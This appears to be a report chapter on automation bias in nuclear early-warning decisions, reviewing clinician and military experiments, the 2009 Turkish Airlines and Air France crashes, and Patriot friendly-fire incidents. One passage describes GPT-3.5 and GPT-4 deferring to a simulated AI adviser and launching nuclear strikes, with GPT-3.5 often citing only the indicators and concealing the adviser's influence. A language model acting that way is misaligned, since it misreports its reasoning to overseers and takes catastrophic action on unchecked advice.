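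A large randomised study of American clinicians compared the effects of good and bad AI advice. According to Stein, accurate advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the small improvement over biased advice without explanations could have been chance. A warning system's explanation of an alarm may therefore give an officer little protection against error.

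Evidence on workload gives little support to the argument that automation frees people to think. The students in Skitka's study found the task just as difficult with the computer as without it, and their joystick control did not improve. In aviation research that Stein reviews, more automation reduced pilots' mental workload, but the pilots watched their main instruments less rather than using the saved effort for checking.

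Time pressure probably increases deference, because checking takes time, but people also defer without it. The clinicians in the randomised study had none of the time pressure of a normal hospital shift. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* cites the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials had ample time to doubt the software and plenty of evidence against it. More time before a launch decision would allow operators to check more, but wouldn't ensure that they did.

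The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Stein cites experiments in which it hardly affected choices between possible gains, but did affect choices involving losses and made people more sensitive to how the options were presented. Every option in a launch decision involves terrible losses, so the way software words and orders the options could have more influence on a president who has only minutes to decide.

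No experiment described here made anyone fear for their own life, let alone for millions of others, so there is little evidence on how extreme stress affects deference to machines. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that stress, workload and time limits can make automation bias worse or reduce it. A frightened officer might rely on the machine because it is hard to think, or might reject it because the threat feels real. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. Nobody has enough evidence to say which reaction would be more common in a nuclear warning centre.

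### Nine thousand people and an aircraft to identify

Most earlier experiments on automation bias used small American samples and civilian tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

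Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits.

If they are right, deference should decline as people gain experience. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes a similar prediction about nuclear risk. But the experiment is weak support for it, because someone who changes an answer may be using the advice well to correct a mistake. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

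The evidence of good judgment is better among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. When they switched answers, those who knew little about AI corrected an error only about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those who knew a lot. General knowledge of AI may help people decide which advice to take, but it might not protect an officer who has worked for years with one system that is nearly always right.

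Some of the deference had nothing to do with machines. When the survey described both advisers as extensively tested, participants changed their answers more often for the human than for the AI. They switched more often for the AI only when both were still in testing. Deference also varied with skill. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time with an AI adviser.

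Participants also followed an AI adviser about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft. Time pressure may not explain the whole increase, because a person who can see less also has good reason to rely more on advice.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

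| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all rounds analysed, including those where the advice was right and this error was impossible. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues restricted to rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Advice was wrong about half the time, so excluding the other rounds roughly doubles the rate. The higher figures are more relevant to a false alarm because they show how often people follow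 a machine that is wrong.

By both measures, cadets made this error less than half as often as civilians. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing. The young civilians changed their answers almost equally often for both.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that participants rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and that both groups rejected correct advice equally often. The rates behind this conclusion, 44% and 45%, are probably much too high. The total of 516 rounds is about the number the cadets would have had with AI advice in the easier half of the test, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so a cadet who answered correctly, saw that the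 AI agreed and kept the answer would apparently count as having rejected correct advice.

By a rough calculation, the AI would have been right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, they disagreed with correct advice in only about 59 rounds. They switched in 29 of these (258 minus 229), which leaves about 30 real rejections, far fewer than 229. Even so, they would have rejected correct advice in about half the rounds where they needed it, and followed wrong advice in only about a tenth of the rounds where it contradicted a correct first answer. Distrust was probably more common than deference among the cadets, but by a smaller margin than in the published figures.

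Not all of this distrust was clearly a mistake, either. An adviser that is right half the time on a question with two answers provides no information, so ignoring it was the best policy. The participants could not have known this, because the survey gave them no feedback on the advice.

The difference between the cadets and the civilians is more convincing than the measure of distrust, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it. Selection could also contribute, because the academy chooses its students and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. The model adjusts for practice scores, but a short practice session is a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the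 test in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and may have trusted AI more or less than they would have in 2025.

The test did not measure omission errors, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had missed. Their answers also had no real consequences. The cadets received a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points for completing the survey. The adviser had no track record, so the experiment could not test how people respond to a machine that has been right many times.

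### A simulated crisis with North Korea

A smaller experiment did give the machine a track record. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis in which 113 people worked through five invented nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned what North Korea had done.

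Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, but Tao controlled its contents. For one group, the assessment roughly matched what happened in all four early crises, while for the other it was obviously wrong once. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the assessment put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

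| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Number of people implied |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser, right so far | 31.4% | about 11 of 35 |
| No AI adviser | 8.8% | about 3 of 34 |
| AI adviser, wrong once before | 9.1% | about 4 of 44 |

Tao's summary gives only the percentages, but these counts fit them and add up to 113. The threefold difference therefore depends on about eight people. With 35 people in the group, the 95% confidence interval around 31.4% runs from about 19% to 48%. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

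Four correct assessments by the machine were enough to persuade some participants in the experiment to start a nuclear war against the evidence in front of them. Yet by the same reasoning as the rule of three, four successes are compatible at 95% confidence with an error rate of up to 53%. The machine's 67% estimate was also above the risk level of about 61% at which participants as a whole became more likely than not to launch, so anyone who simply adopted that estimate would have tended to strike.

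Tao's experiment had no group with a human adviser, and Tao acknowledges that a credible human assessment might have been just as persuasive. Horowitz and Kahn's results make this quite likely. The experiment may have measured deference to any adviser with a good record, which would still be dangerous. A president would probably hear a machine's assessment from a general, and might not know how much of it came from software.

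Most of the participants were young, and 68% reported no relevant expertise. Real decision-makers would know more and might be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They could also have years of good experience with a system that analyses thousands of indicators they have no time to read. Tao thinks the bias could be larger or smaller in reality, and the evidence does not show which.

The group that had seen the adviser fail launched about as rarely as the group with no adviser, so showing trainees such failures is a promising part of training. But the experiment did not include a crisis in which the indicators looked calm and the AI's warning was right. Horowitz and Kahn note that people distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable, so the people who ignored Tao's false warning might have ignored a true one as well.

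Tao also ran the experiment on two language models, with ten runs per group. Without advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With the adviser that had been right so far, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 wrote that the indicators themselves looked dangerous and did not mention the adviser. Both models are long out of date and the samples are small, so these results are mainly of historical interest. They showed early on that one program can defer to another, and that two programs can agree without judging independently.

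### Which mistake is more dangerous

The experiments mostly measure how often people wrongly trust or distrust a machine, but the danger also depends on what the machine reports. An officer who trusts a false alarm, or distrusts software that correctly identifies an alarm as a sensor fault, moves the country closer to a launch. Trusting a false all-clear or dismissing a real warning leads the officer to wait.

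For a country with missile submarines that could survive an attack, waiting is usually the less disastrous mistake, because it could still retaliate. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war that nobody intended. Deferring to an alarm is therefore the greater danger for the United States and Russia, even if people reject machine advice more often than they follow it wrongly.

Warning officers are the most at risk of slowly coming to trust the system too much, because they would use it every day. They are also best placed to catch its errors, provided they still have the separate sensor feeds and routinely read them. The West Point results give some hope that trained officers would resist a wrong recommendation from an unfamiliar system, but they do not show how the same officers would behave after ten years with a system that had almost never been wrong.

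A president can check very little in the few minutes available. If the officers have already accepted the machine's error, the president will hear it as the agreed judgment of the military.

Distrust is likely to be a bigger problem than deference with a new system, especially one that has just made a visible mistake. Crews might ignore software that could have shown an alarm was false. Distrust is also a serious problem for software that reports faults, because an officer who believes an attack is coming may not want to accept that a sensor has failed.

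A government that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike has the most to lose by dismissing a true alarm. Its leaders would therefore have the strongest reason to act on a machine's warning without checking it, and if the warning were false, their mistake would be the hardest to reverse.

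## What the crashes of Air France 447 and Turkish Airlines 1951 show

Unlike the students who trusted a faulty computer in a simulated cockpit, airline pilots stake their lives on the systems they supervise and train on them for years. In 2009 two airliners crashed just over three months apart after sensors fed wrong data to their automation, though both aircraft could still fly. Investigators recovered the flight recorders from both wrecks, so the public record shows almost second by second what the machines did and how the crews reacted, in far more detail than any public account of a nuclear false alarm.

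### Turkish Airlines 1951: engines at idle too soon

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

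On the approach, the autopilot steered and controlled the angle of the nose, while the autothrottle adjusted engine power to hold the speed the pilots had selected. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal bounced off the ground. The left one had given wrong readings since shortly after take-off, and during the approach it showed −8 feet when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet.

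Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a mode called "retard flare", which cuts the engines to idle. It does this when the measured height is below 27 feet, the wing flaps are extended far enough, and the aircraft is not holding or heading for a selected altitude. The false reading satisfied the height condition, and the crew unknowingly satisfied the others when they extended the flaps and then began descending from 2,000 feet.

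Nothing looked wrong at first, because the pilots would have expected the engines to be at idle while the aircraft slowed and descended to the glide path (the ideal descent path to the runway) from above. It had to approach from above because air traffic control had lined it up fairly close to the runway, as it often did at Schiphol, but had not told the crew to descend below 2,000 feet. Soon after the aircraft reached the glide path at about 1,300 feet, it needed power again, but the engines stayed at idle. The autopilot kept it on the path by raising the nose further and further, which preserved the lift for a while as the speed fell.

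At about 750 feet the speed dropped below the selected 144 knots (267 kilometres per hour). The pilots could see several signs of trouble: the word "RETARD" on both main displays, the falling speed, a flashing frame around the speed once it reached 126 knots, and the aircraft's nose pointing much too high. They were still working through the landing checklist. Twenty-four seconds after the speed fell below 144 knots, at 460 feet, the control columns began to shake to warn that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose most of their lift.

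A prompt recovery would still have saved the aircraft. The first officer immediately pushed the control column and the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls, which probably interrupted him. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the throttles back to idle. Nobody pushed them fully forward until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled and, with about 350 feet of height left, was too low to recover.

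### Why the working altimeter did not help

The right-hand altimeter was correct throughout, but the autothrottle normally took its height from the left-hand one. It would switch only if the left system identified its own reading as faulty. The left system classified −8 feet as valid, so the autothrottle never switched. This arrangement did not require the autothrottle to compare the two readings.

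The right-hand autopilot was in use and took its height from the right altimeter, so it was still flying the aircraft down the glide path while another part of the automation was landing it. The captain's display showed −8 feet, while the first officer's showed the true height.

The crew knew about the fault. It had set off false warnings about the landing gear, after which the captain remarked "radio altimeter", and the third pilot mentioned the failure again about 70 seconds before the control columns shook. They did not know that the autothrottle depended on that altimeter. Their manuals did not explain it, and the Dutch Safety Board concluded that they could not have known. But they could have noticed the speed without knowing this.

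The first officer was new to the airline and the captain was instructing him, so a third pilot, the "safety pilot", sat behind them to point out anything they missed. As the speed fell, he told the captain that the cabin was ready and then warned the cabin crew to prepare for landing. He pointed out the low speed only after the control columns began to shake.

Boeing's safety board had discussed this hazard in 2004, five years before the Turkish Airlines crash, when it reviewed two incidents in which negative altimeter readings had triggered the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After simulator tests and a statistical analysis, Boeing decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because it expected pilots to have enough warning to step in.

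Crews usually handled the fault safely. The same aircraft had had similar trouble on each of the two days before the crash, and both times the crew switched off the automation and landed safely. Crews in four later incidents did the same, though Boeing's message to 737 operators a week after the crash may have made some of them more alert. Boeing's assumption that crews would step in was therefore reasonable for most flights. But these successes also made the fault look harmless, because there are few accidents to investigate when the human backup nearly always works.

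### Air France 447: a sudden handover

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's civil aviation investigator, published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Air France 447 was cruising at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight computers compare three speed measurements and discard one that differs from the other two. This works if only one probe fails. But the ice affected several probes at once, which is called a common-cause failure, and the computers could not determine which speed was right.

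At 2:10:05 a.m. UTC, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine power. The flight controls also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers limit the pilot's commands so that the aircraft cannot stall, even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. Alternate law lacks this protection and leaves the crew with only a stall warning.

The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot at the controls, the less experienced of the two in the cockpit, made large sideways movements with the stick and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.

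Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot applied full power but kept making nose-up inputs, when only lowering the nose could have saved the aircraft. It reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell, hitting the sea at 2:14:28. The speed on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds, and all the displayed speeds had been right again about a minute after the disconnection, while the aircraft was still near the top of its climb.

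BEA could not establish why the pilot kept pulling back, but it gives several plausible reasons. He was startled and probably under great stress. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, because the warning screen listed a maximum speed but no minimum, and because pilots tend to associate vibration with excessive speed. He may also have believed that an Airbus could not stall, which had been true until the aircraft lost its stall protection.

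The cockpit displays and alarms gave the pilot little help. The screen listed the fault's effects, such as the loss of the autopilot, but showed no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. Guidance bars on the main display, which show where to point the nose, vanished and then came back by themselves. When the stall warning began, they indicated a slight climb.

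### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The stall warning uses sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. These sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so to prevent false warnings, the system ignores them when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots.

Air France 447 fell steeply with its nose up. In the last recorded data, it was moving forward at 107 knots and down at 10,912 feet per minute (about 108 knots). Air was reaching the forward-facing probes from below, so their speed readings were far too low. After 54 seconds, the readings dropped below the limit and the stall warning stopped, just after the captain had returned to the cockpit. The angle of attack had by then passed 40 degrees, and the stall had deepened.

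When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right action, the measured speeds rose, the angle-of-attack readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. On at least two occasions he reacted by pulling the nose up, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning.

This flaw probably did not cause the crash. According to BEA, it was doubtless already too late to recover when the captain returned, and the pilots had not acted on the 54 seconds of correct, continuous warning before that. But the on-and-off alarm made it harder for the captain to understand what was happening. The rule behind it was a sensible precaution against false alarms, but its designers had not allowed for an aircraft in flight with a measured airspeed below 60 knots.

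### Two different failures

| | Turkish Airlines 1951 | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | One of two altimeters | Several speed probes, probably at once |
| Did the automation detect it? | No | Yes |
| What the automation did | Cut the engines to idle | Disconnected and removed the stall protection |
| Time the crew had | 24 seconds from low speed to stall warning | 46 seconds from disconnection to continuous stall warning |
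| From that warning to impact | About 15 seconds | 3 minutes 37 seconds |
| Response to the warning | Immediate, but full power came too late | Full power, with the nose still up |

The Turkish Airlines crew failed to monitor automation that was acting on one bad sensor. This was largely an omission error, since nobody noticed the falling speed until an alarm sounded. Trust in the autothrottle presumably contributed, but so did a late checklist, a training flight and manuals that left out an important connection.

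The Air France crew faced what engineers call the handover problem. A machine does a task for hours and then, often because conditions have become too difficult for it, returns control to people who have had little to do and don't know what has gone wrong.

The crew of Air France 447 failed to act on a correct stall warning, so the crash is a poor example of simple deference to a machine. Deference may still have played a part. The BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow the guidance bars, and their nose-up command may have convinced him that the stall warning was irrelevant. If so, he trusted the wrong one of two conflicting automatic systems.

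BEA studied earlier flights on which iced probes gave false speed readings, and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. They had some reason to doubt it, because in alternate law moderate turbulence at cruising height can briefly set off the warning when there is no real danger. Failing to react was common, but these flights ended safely because the aircraft stayed close to their flight paths rather than climbing steeply as Air France 447 did.

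Preventing one of these failures can create the other. If the autothrottle on the Turkish aircraft had compared the two altimeters, it would have detected that they disagreed, but two readings would not have been enough to determine which was right. It would have had to alert the pilots or hand over to them, as the Airbus did. That would probably have been much safer, given that other 737 crews switched off the automation and landed, but detecting a fault helps only if the people who take over know what to do next.

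### Skills that pilots lost or never had

Horowitz and colleagues warn that people may be unable to take over from a machine because relying on it has eroded their skills. The Air France evidence supports this only in part. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the six months before the crash but had made only 16 landings. Most long-haul flying consists of supervising the autopilot. A safety review by Air France itself had found that some long-haul pilots had poor piloting skills.

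The pilots of Air France 447 could hardly have lost their skill at hand-flying an airliner at high altitude, because their training had not included it. The two co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the stall warning and had a response ready. At cruising altitude, the wing is much closer to a stall, and an increase of about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack is enough to trigger the warning.

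All three pilots had also practised a loss of reliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season. The exercise did not produce the many messages that appeared on the screen during the real flight, and the crew never connected what they saw with the procedure they had learned. BEA points out that trainees more or less know which failure is coming, so an exercise cannot reproduce the shock of a real failure.

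The Turkish Airlines crash gives clearer, though still limited, evidence that practice matters. The first officer reacted at once to the warning from the shaking column. He had recently completed the aircraft's training course, which covered that warning. The captain had probably not practised responding to it for many years, because the rules required no refresher. One crew cannot prove that practice made the difference, and the captain may have intervened only because he was the instructor.

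Nuclear warning crews hold frequent exercises, but these have the same weakness if the crews know roughly when the alarm will come and what kind it will be. After a handover, they would need to be able to read raw satellite and radar data and notice what does not fit. If software normally does this for them, they will need to practise without it.

### How the nuclear debate uses these crashes

Writers on military automation and nuclear weapons have mostly used Air France 447, and Paul Scharre contributed to the three most relevant examples. He suggested the crash as a case study for a Breaking Defense article, which covers handovers in military systems but not nuclear launch. In the article, Scharre argued that nobody can reasonably be expected to do nothing 99% of the time "and then leap in", and that an inattentive supervisor provides only "the illusion of human judgment".

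The article gets some details of the crash wrong. It says the autopilot would normally have overridden dangerous commands, but the flight-control computers provide that protection, even when a pilot is flying by hand. It also says investigators could not explain the pilot's actions, although the BEA offered several reasons. The mistake about the autopilot matters for the argument because the crew lost both the autopilot and the separate protection that would have caught their errors at the same moment.

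In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues brought the crash of Air France 447 into the nuclear debate to show that people can misunderstand complex automation and cause a disaster even when they have manual control. This explanation is consistent with the evidence that the pilot may have believed his aircraft could not stall. But it leaves out more basic failures, including pulling the nose up in the first place and not using the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

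*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, War on the Rocks, 2024) cites Air France 447 together with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. It argues that a person who passively watches a machine for hours cannot realistically be expected to suddenly spot a problem and take over correctly, so keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions is not enough. The Air France and Turkish Airlines crashes, both in 2009, support this, although at least six other 737 crews handled similar altimeter trouble by switching off automation, and landed safely.

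Turkish Airlines 1951 would be the better example for anyone worried that warning officers will stop checking. The automation acted on a single bad input as if it were correct, and three qualified people all missed what was happening even though a neighbouring display showed the correct data.

### Where the comparison with nuclear warning holds

Bad sensor data started both accidents, as it has started several nuclear false alarms. The altimeters on the Turkish Airlines flight show that a backup sensor gives no protection against undetected errors if it takes over only when the first sensor reports a fault. For dual phenomenology to work, a person or computer has to compare the satellite and radar data every time, even when both systems appear healthy.

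An officer in a warning centre could easily end up in the Turkish crew's position, knowing that a radar is faulty but not which of the software's conclusions depend on it. The more sources the software merges, the harder it is to work out those dependencies during an alarm.

Displays cause similar trouble in cockpits and nuclear command. The Airbus screen showed the crew the consequences of the failure, but they had to find the cause themselves. War on the Rocks gives a nuclear example of poor wording, in which a program that has detected a missile being fuelled might report "preparing to launch" instead of "fueling". "Preparing to launch" is a conclusion, and an officer who sees only that has less reason to look for an innocent explanation.

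Rules that suppress false alarms also need testing against extreme cases. The Airbus's stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed was so low that the software rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. Warning software that discards data from damaged or erratic sensors could likewise stop issuing alerts if an attack began with strikes on those sensors. Crews would have to know that the absence of an alert can mean either that nothing is happening or that the system has lost usable sensor data.

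Pilots in an emergency and a president deciding whether to launch both have little time, although a president with ten minutes has far longer than either crew had. The captain of Air France 447 is the closest counterpart to a leader joining an emergency call. He returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, to alarms and two frightened colleagues who told him they had "tried everything". He had missed the events that explained the situation and had hardly any time to ask about them.

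The biggest difference between the cockpit and the warning centre is how rare the emergencies are. An airline pilot may never encounter iced speed probes or a real stall. American warning officers in 1979 had constant practice in doubting signals and could check some sensors directly. This presumably helps explain why they handled that November's false attack warning far better than the Air France crew handled their emergency. If software checked most signals for them, officers would get less of this practice and would be more like the crew of Air France 447.

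### What aviation has that nuclear warning lacks

Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has made commercial flying safer, and neither crash is an argument for removing it from airliners. Air France 447 even provides some evidence for automation's benefits, because the pilot could have held the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft if the stall protection had remained active. A nuclear equivalent would be software that prevents a hasty action and leaves the decision with people, for example by blocking an alarm that only one kind of sensor supports.

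Airlines can also measure how often such systems fail. Air France alone made about 350,000 flights a year. If a certain failure never occurred in that many flights, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 117,000 flights. There is no comparable record for nuclear attacks, so the failure rate of an automated launch system during one can't be estimated this way.

Even aviation does not always learn from its data. Turkish Airlines pilots filed 550 safety reports in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeter problems that later turned up in recorded flight data. Boeing received about 400,000 technical reports a year on all its aircraft, and very few concerned this fault. Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew that ice could block the probes, and some had begun replacing them. They considered the risk under control because a procedure for lost airspeed existed, but they overlooked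 that crews in earlier incidents had not been using it.

Every airline and manufacturer could then learn about these mistakes from the public investigations. BEA made 41 safety recommendations, and the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing and regulators to consider an audible low-speed warning. Nuclear forces also investigate their failures, and the United States changed its equipment after failures in 1979 and 1980. But nuclear forces publish much less than aviation investigators, and Russian or Chinese officers are unlikely to learn from an American near-accident that stays classified.

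Some design ideas from aviation apply to nuclear warning more easily than the statistics do. Igor Cherepinsky, who led autonomy programs at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that designers often hand control back to a person when they do not know how to solve a problem. His team tried to build a system that keeps monitoring while the pilot flies and returns tasks only when the pilot is ready. Warning software could keep checking an officer's reasoning after it has flagged a disagreement between sensors, but it cannot wait until the officer is ready, because the missile's flight time sets the deadline.

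Aviation also has a safety rule that pilots can follow without knowing what has gone wrong. Turkish Airlines required its pilots to abandon a landing in poor visibility if they had not finished their preparations by 1,000 feet. The crew of flight 1951 had not finished, but they called out 1,000 feet and then 500 feet and continued the landing. Climbing away would have saved them even if they never understood the altimeter problem. A similar nuclear rule would prohibit a launch while any checks were incomplete, but leaders who feared losing their weapons would be under much greater pressure to ignore it than those pilots were.

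Pilots can see the true state of their aircraft if they look in the right place. The Turkish crew had a correct speed display throughout, and the Air France crew could watch their altitude falling by about 10,000 feet a minute. Both crews could also see within seconds whether an action had helped. Warning officers can call other command posts, compare data and let a doubtful alarm pass, whereas pilots have to keep flying. But until the predicted time of impact, the officers have only their sensors to judge whether an attack is real, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch.

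## Military operators and automated air defence: Patriot and USS Vincennes

An air-defence crew's work is more like nuclear warning than an airline pilot's is. The crew watches radar tracks, has minutes or less to decide whether one is an attack, and cannot undo a mistaken shot. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Writers on military AI have cited all three shootdowns as cases of people trusting a machine too much, which the record supports for Patriot but much less for the Vincennes.

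### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Its computer classifies each radar track by speed, position, electronic emissions and the reply to a coded radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. The system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

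The firing logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, heard this from an engineer at the main contractor. He thinks near-total automation was reasonable for Safeguard because a country already under nuclear attack would tolerate more mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded skies where a radar track is much easier to misidentify.

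When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for people to control each step. Despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was very pleased with the system after the war. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on it, but the paper had little effect. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 the Army's manual made automatic engagement the default.

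### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot classified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, so the Patriot crew had reason to think they were the target. They fired, killing both airmen. According to Aviation Week, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty IFF transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The British defence ministry also blamed the IFF failure, but according to The Register (2004), it criticised the troops' inexperience, heavy reliance on technology, and lack of equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

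It is unclear whether a person approved this shot. Hawley's account suggests that the batteries were in automatic mode, but Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents, presumably including the Tornado, an operator confirmed a wrongly identified track in semi-automatic mode. The difference may matter less than it seems. Hawley argues that a badly trained crew approves whatever an automated system proposes, so any such system is fully automatic in practice.

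Commanders then wanted a "second look" before each shot, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier, died instantly.

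With the new safeguard in place, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. Similarly, the preparatory steps that nuclear forces take after a warning remain precautions only if completing them does not trigger an automatic process.

Hawley gives no exact time for either decision. In 2004 the general commanding Patriot's home base asked how crews could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom "followed by one minute of panic". An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for not stopping the engagement. Hawley considers this unfair. He doubts the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft, and thinks both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

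### Why the crews trusted it

According to Kahn and colleagues, Army doctrine, training and success in 1991 had biased operators towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". After 1991 the Army had put less experienced soldiers in the crews and shortened their training. An Army board criticised that training for teaching "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that traces part of the problem to twelve years of training mainly on ballistic missiles. The officers' skill at tracking everything else in the air had "atrophied".

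The equipment was also at fault. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot had too much autonomy, that IFF performed poorly, and that the Army had failed to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as calling the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had properly fixed it.

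The crews had some reason to trust Patriot. The Army said that it shot down all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged (Riggs, 2004, *Blue On Blue*). Hawley himself still favours heavy automation against a large salvo of missiles, because it would overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each shot.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile attack allows, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, which Hawley calls lucky. The Army later accepted that the system can be wrong and began teaching crews to question its classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially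 when events did not follow the test script.

### Iran Air 655

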